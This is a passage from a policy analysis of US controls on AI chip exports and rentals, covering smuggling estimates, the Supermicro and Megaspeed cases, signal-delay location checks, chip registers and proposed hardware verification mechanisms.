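The main argument for the rule is consistency. If the United States withholds advanced chips from Chinese companies because of what they might compute, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Shanghai or Johor. The Bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and is concerned that such computing power could support the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. The amounts are large enough to matter, even on King's lower estimate.

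The government's policy is not entirely consistent. The H200 has roughly the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, and since January the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered applications to sell H200s to China case by case, the same standard it now applies to rentals. The more powerful B200 exceeds that policy's limit of 21,000 TPP, so the Bureau still presumes it will refuse applications to export it to China, but it will consider case by case whether a Chinese company may rent a B200 located in Jakarta.

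A reasonable explanation for treating rentals more leniently than sales is that a provider can still cut off a customer. Licensing makes the best use of this control if officials attach conditions and withdraw permission when a customer breaks them. Approving nearly every application would add paperwork but barely restrict the trade, while refusing nearly all of them would discourage applications and deprive officials of the information they contain.

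### Lost intelligence and lost customers

That trade-off is central to the intelligence argument for allowing Chinese rentals, which is that American agencies can learn more about a customer of Google or Microsoft than about a customer of Huawei. The new rule could drive away some of the customers whose records are easiest for American agencies to obtain, because American cloud companies also need licences to serve large Chinese customers from foreign data centres. Some customers might instead rent chips inside the United States, where agencies could see even more, but the Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau block those rentals too. The argument is weaker in one respect than it was before November, because licensing gives the government a routine way to learn about these rentals, which it previously lacked, at least for companies willing to apply.

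Industry's objections are mostly about cost and uncertainty. *AI Export Controls*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, argues that the Remote Access Security Act would probably slow the development of AI in the United States as well as in rival countries. The November rule could have a similar effect if it reduces sales that help pay for American research. SIA's earlier complaint about worldwide quotas applies less to the new rule, which sets no quotas and exempts smaller customers. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as important subjects for companies to raise during the comment period. Small changes to these two provisions would also have the largest effect on the number of customers covered.

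Tan's concern that operators will turn to Chinese chips applies to licences as well as to customer checks. A data centre in Johor that installed Huawei chips for its Chinese tenants might then keep buying from Huawei. The shortage of such chips limits this for now, but it becomes more plausible over several years. A rule that kept China's AI weaker for an extra year but gave Huawei a permanent market would hurt the United States more than it helped, and nobody could judge from the rule's first few weeks whether it would have that result.

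### American law in foreign data centres

The rule can apply to foreign companies using foreign-made servers. US export rules normally ignore a foreign-made product if controlled American parts account for only a small share of its value, an exception called *de minimis*. According to Morrison Foerster, companies cannot use the exception here, so a single covered American chip is enough to bring a server built in Taiwan under the rule. A Norwegian company might therefore need the US government's permission to rent a Taiwanese server in Oslo to a Singaporean company.

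The American answer is that the chip came with conditions and the Norwegian company could have bought a different one. That is fair for new purchases, but harder to defend for an operator that bought its chips before November 2026 and signed a five-year lease with a Chinese tenant. Such an operator can apply for a licence during the 90-day period, but has no assurance that the Bureau will approve it.

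The Bureau is also watching for countries that "tolerate evasion", and has threatened them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export system. Rhodium Group wrote that, with the 2023 controls, American officials were betting that industry and partner countries would eventually stop resisting. So far, governments in Southeast Asia have been cautious in public. Malaysia has told data centres to comply. Singapore called itself "a trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*) and is discussing the details with American officials.

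The economic risk to the region is considerable, though its size is uncertain. Garekar writes that the crackdown could "snuff out" the data-centre boom, but that may be too gloomy, because American companies, among the largest investors, can still import chips without a licence if their suppliers file the reports. Local operators and those with Chinese customers face more risk. Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) expect some damage to the region's reputation, but the article also describes the rule as a chance to tighten local oversight. For example, a Malaysian register of large tenants that covered customers of every nationality would help more with AI risk than the American rule does.

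### Retaliation and enforcement

China's government has long accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. They would have applied even to some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as American rules apply to foreign-made servers with American chips. China suspended the controls the following month as part of a trade truce. It could respond with similar controls again, or by discouraging its companies from renting American chips at all. Either would hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI data centres or Chinese developers.

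China could threaten to retaliate against any export control, so the threat alone is not a reason to reject this rule. But the rule should be effective enough to justify the risk. If Chinese companies can easily avoid it by splitting orders or using brokers to hide their identity, the United States would risk retaliation for little benefit.

How easily they can avoid it depends partly on how many staff the Bureau has. It has only a few hundred employees to oversee all American exports of controlled goods. To check one application properly, an official may have to trace a tenant's ultimate parent, read a lease and confirm that two sites are not linked. The new requirement for the five countries will add applications from operators with no Chinese customers, at about the same time as existing landlords apply to meet the February deadline. A long queue would delay a Thai university that filled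 in the forms correctly, but not an operator that avoided applying by concealing its tenant.

The Bureau could reduce its workload by approving operators instead of individual shipments. An operator that accepted inspections, identified its large tenants and reported changes every month could receive chips under a single long-term licence. Officials would have more time for the operators that refused to join, and foreign operators would have a commercial reason to show officials their lists of tenants. The Bureau set up a similar scheme for foreign data centres in 2024.

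## Tracking chips and finding undeclared data centres

American officials learn where an operator's chips are when it applies for an export licence. But an operator that has secretly moved its chips to China will not apply, so officials also need checks that don't depend on operators' honesty. They can locate a known chip by timing its replies to a distant server. To check whether owners have declared all their chips, they can compare sales records with owners' inventories. They can look for large undeclared data centres in satellite images and electricity records.

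### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The figure combines two estimates. The first is based on chips leaving the legal trade, where indictments and press reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch AI adjusts this total down for errors in the allegations and up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second is based on the grey market in China and multiplies the number of sellers by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Both estimates draw on some of the same press reports, so their rough agreement is weaker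 evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Most of the uncertainty about the total number of smuggled chips comes from the detection rate, the share of them that have been found. If 100,000 have been found, the total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers that range plausible and uses a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

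CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

Customs data provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs figures can also differ because countries classify goods differently or a shipment passes through a third country.

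### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest prosecution covered by Epoch AI's estimate concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. The Justice Department accuses them of selling $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. According to the indictment, the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers, and brokers diverted most of them. It specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The evidence is firmer in a smaller case, in which the company Hao Global made a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

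If the indictment is right, the mismatch between the buyer's orders and its floor space or electricity supply would have been a better clue than its name and delivery address, which would have revealed little.

The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is more ambiguous. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit.

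American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and carried out an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg findings that the company imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off. If both reports are right, a customer can still buy chips through someone else after the chip designer refuses to sell to it.

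Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found "no evidence of any violations". Nvidia has also said it investigated the claims and found them false. An inspection can confirm which chips are in a building, but inspectors can tell whether any are missing only if they have a complete list to check against.

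### Timing a chip's reply

A location check can use signal delay to limit how far a chip could be from a trusted server, because no message can travel faster than light. The server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server records how long this takes. Without the signature, another computer near the server could answer in the chip's place.

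Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose an operator declares that a chip is near Singapore but moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The signal needs at least 13 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip cannot answer a server in Singapore in under 26 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen, but a reply in 30 would not prove that the chip was there. A slow connection inside Singapore could cause the same delay, so the server would repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

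An operator can delay a chip's signal to a server but cannot speed it up, so it can make the chip look farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives this as the main advantage over satellite navigation, whose signals are easier to fake.

The servers have to be close enough to the chip to give a useful location. Hanoi is about 130 km from the Chinese border. If a chip replies to a server there within 1 millisecond, it is within 100 km and so outside China, but a reply that takes 2 milliseconds could come from either side of the border. Even in good conditions the method is accurate only to about 20 miles (32 km), so it cannot reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor.

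A location check also does not show who rents the chip. The racks that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used in Jakarta would have passed, because they were where their Indonesian owner said they were.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software locates chips by combining server readings and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Operators can use the results in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

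Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. The location-verification software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is modest given that Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. It relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

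Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Either a signal-delay check or periodic inspections would qualify. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, which is a good reason to require inspections at short notice.

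The Act is not yet law. On 8 December 2026, negotiators released a text of the annual defence bill that includes it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both houses of Congress still have to vote on the text.

The American chip industry's association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing, though its new requirement for foreign cloud companies supports Foster's account, at least for the newest chips.

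China objects for a different reason. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, and cited American proposals to add tracking to chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The complaint suited the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy domestic chips, but a government that depends on foreign hardware has reason to worry about a function that another government could use to locate its data centres.

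### Registers and inspections

A chip register would record every advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and each later sale. Officials could then compare the number of chips factories produced with the number owners declared. If a company had bought 136,000 chips and declared 86,000, officials could see the gap of 50,000 without a press investigation. IAPS recommends combining a register with signal-delay checks. If a chip stopped responding, officials would know which owner to ask.

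Inspectors would not have to count everything. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips and 500 are missing. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent.

If only 50 chips were missing, the same sample would have about a 26 per cent chance of revealing the loss. Sampling is therefore better at detecting large diversions than small thefts.

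Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways of checking a chip's location: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. One of the researchers told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the more than 10 million scenarios the researchers simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks, though that result depends on their assumptions about costs and smuggling. They still recommend inspections for following up suspicious results, which seems right, since a chip that doesn't respond may just be broken or switched off.

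A register can list only chips that its members have handled, so an American register would omit the processors Huawei makes for Chinese customers and could never be a complete record of the world's AI compute.

### Meters and locks inside the chip

Some proposals would build the checks into the hardware. A meter could count a chip's operations to verify a developer's claim about the size of a training run. An offline licence would go further and let the chip run at full capacity only while it held a valid cryptographic permit. Tamper-resistant hardware is meant to stop the chip's owner from altering the meter or bypassing the licence.

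These ideas are at very different stages of development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. Drawing on a workshop of specialists in hardware, machine learning and policy, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that privacy, cost, deployment time and protection against tampering all required more research.

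| Mechanism | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and operating records | Deployable now |
| Electricity monitoring to detect large computing sites | Deployable now |
| Electricity monitoring, with other signals, to identify AI work | Near-term engineering |
| Meters inside chips | Needs research and development |

One design would add 10,000 small security circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, or at most 400 million in total. That is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, so space on the chip is not the main obstacle. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's low-level software might be able to interfere with them.

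Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the new hardware and another four years before enough chips have it. If work began in January 2027, officials could not rely on it until between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari also argues that the hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than prevent it. That is a more realistic goal, but someone would then have to visit the site to check for tampering.

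### Finding a large data centre

None of these checks can find a building that officials don't know exists. But a large data centre is hard to hide. xAI's Colossus needs an estimated 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Supplying that much electricity takes heavy power lines and transformers, and removing the heat takes rows of cooling units. Satellite images taken over several months can show the construction, and infrared images can show whether the site is giving off heat.

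Images cannot show which chips are inside a data centre or who uses them. Electricity records can help estimate its scale. A site drawing 30 megawatts could house about 20,000 chips that use 1.5 kilowatts each. But the site might also run weather simulations or store videos, and Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors relying on electricity monitoring alone would mistake such work for AI training. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need sensors near the chips, like those that cloud providers might use to recognise workloads.

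Supplier documents can reveal the hardware. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by Chinese universities. Investigators can do this work from abroad without anyone's permission, but a government can make it harder by publishing less.

Employees can provide information that documents leave out. If 200 people know that a site is undeclared, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 87 per cent. In practice their decisions are not independent, since a threat that silences one employee will probably silence others, so the calculation is more a reason to protect informants than a forecast. Small, dispersed sites are harder to find by any of these methods.

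### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival governments could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. It covers only large-scale computing, defined as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to verify that declared work was what the owner claimed, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper proposes six layers of checks.

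| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may distrust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
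| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Hard for third parties to verify |

Satellite images and public information supplement these layers. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until substantial further research is done. The three layers that rely on people and intelligence agencies could start with relatively little preparation.

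Whistleblowing and interviews are less independent of each other than the researchers suggest when they call the layers "largely independent". A government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both. Combining interviews with power meters would therefore be more convincing than combining two programmes that depend on the same staff.

Inspectors would also need permission to enter data centres. Governments could grant it in a treaty, as they have for nuclear sites, or a chip exporter could make it a condition of sale. Conditions of sale are quicker to introduce, but they apply only to customers who still want to buy.

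### Objections to tracking

One objection is that security features may have flaws of their own. An attacker who found a flaw in a location check might fake a chip's position. A flaw in a remote lock would be far worse, because the attacker might shut down the hospitals and banks that relied on the chips. That is a strong reason to keep location checks separate from any means of disabling a chip. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

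The risk of surveillance also depends on how the tracking is designed. A signal-delay check reveals a chip's approximate location but none of its owner's data. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the method protects privacy. That is reasonable for a single check, but thousands of checks combined with a register would give the American government a map of other countries' data centres. To prevent this, the host country could run the servers and report only the chips that failed the check, if the United States trusted it to do so.

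Cost is a weaker objection to location checks than to new hardware. IAPS found that software-only checks would be feasible and relatively cheap. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible on a large scale, but occasional checks do not have to be in real time. The article also argues that a chip's location does not reveal who controls it. That objection is harder to answer, and officials would still need customer checks to identify who controls the chip.

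Foreign buyers may also resent American controls inside machines they own. Supporters reply that reliable location checks would let the United States approve more exports. O'Gara and colleagues agree this is possible but warn that officials might need extremely high confidence before relaxing any controls. A country that accepted tracking would therefore have no assurance of getting more chips in return unless the United States promised them in an agreement.

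Chips that companies have already sold are the hardest to track. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, which are older than the families that Nvidia's signed reports cover. The House committee's version of the Act would apply when a company exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips that stay with their present owners. A smuggler in China would have no reason to install the software anyway. Investigators will have to keep relying on trade records, informants and intelligence to find those chips.
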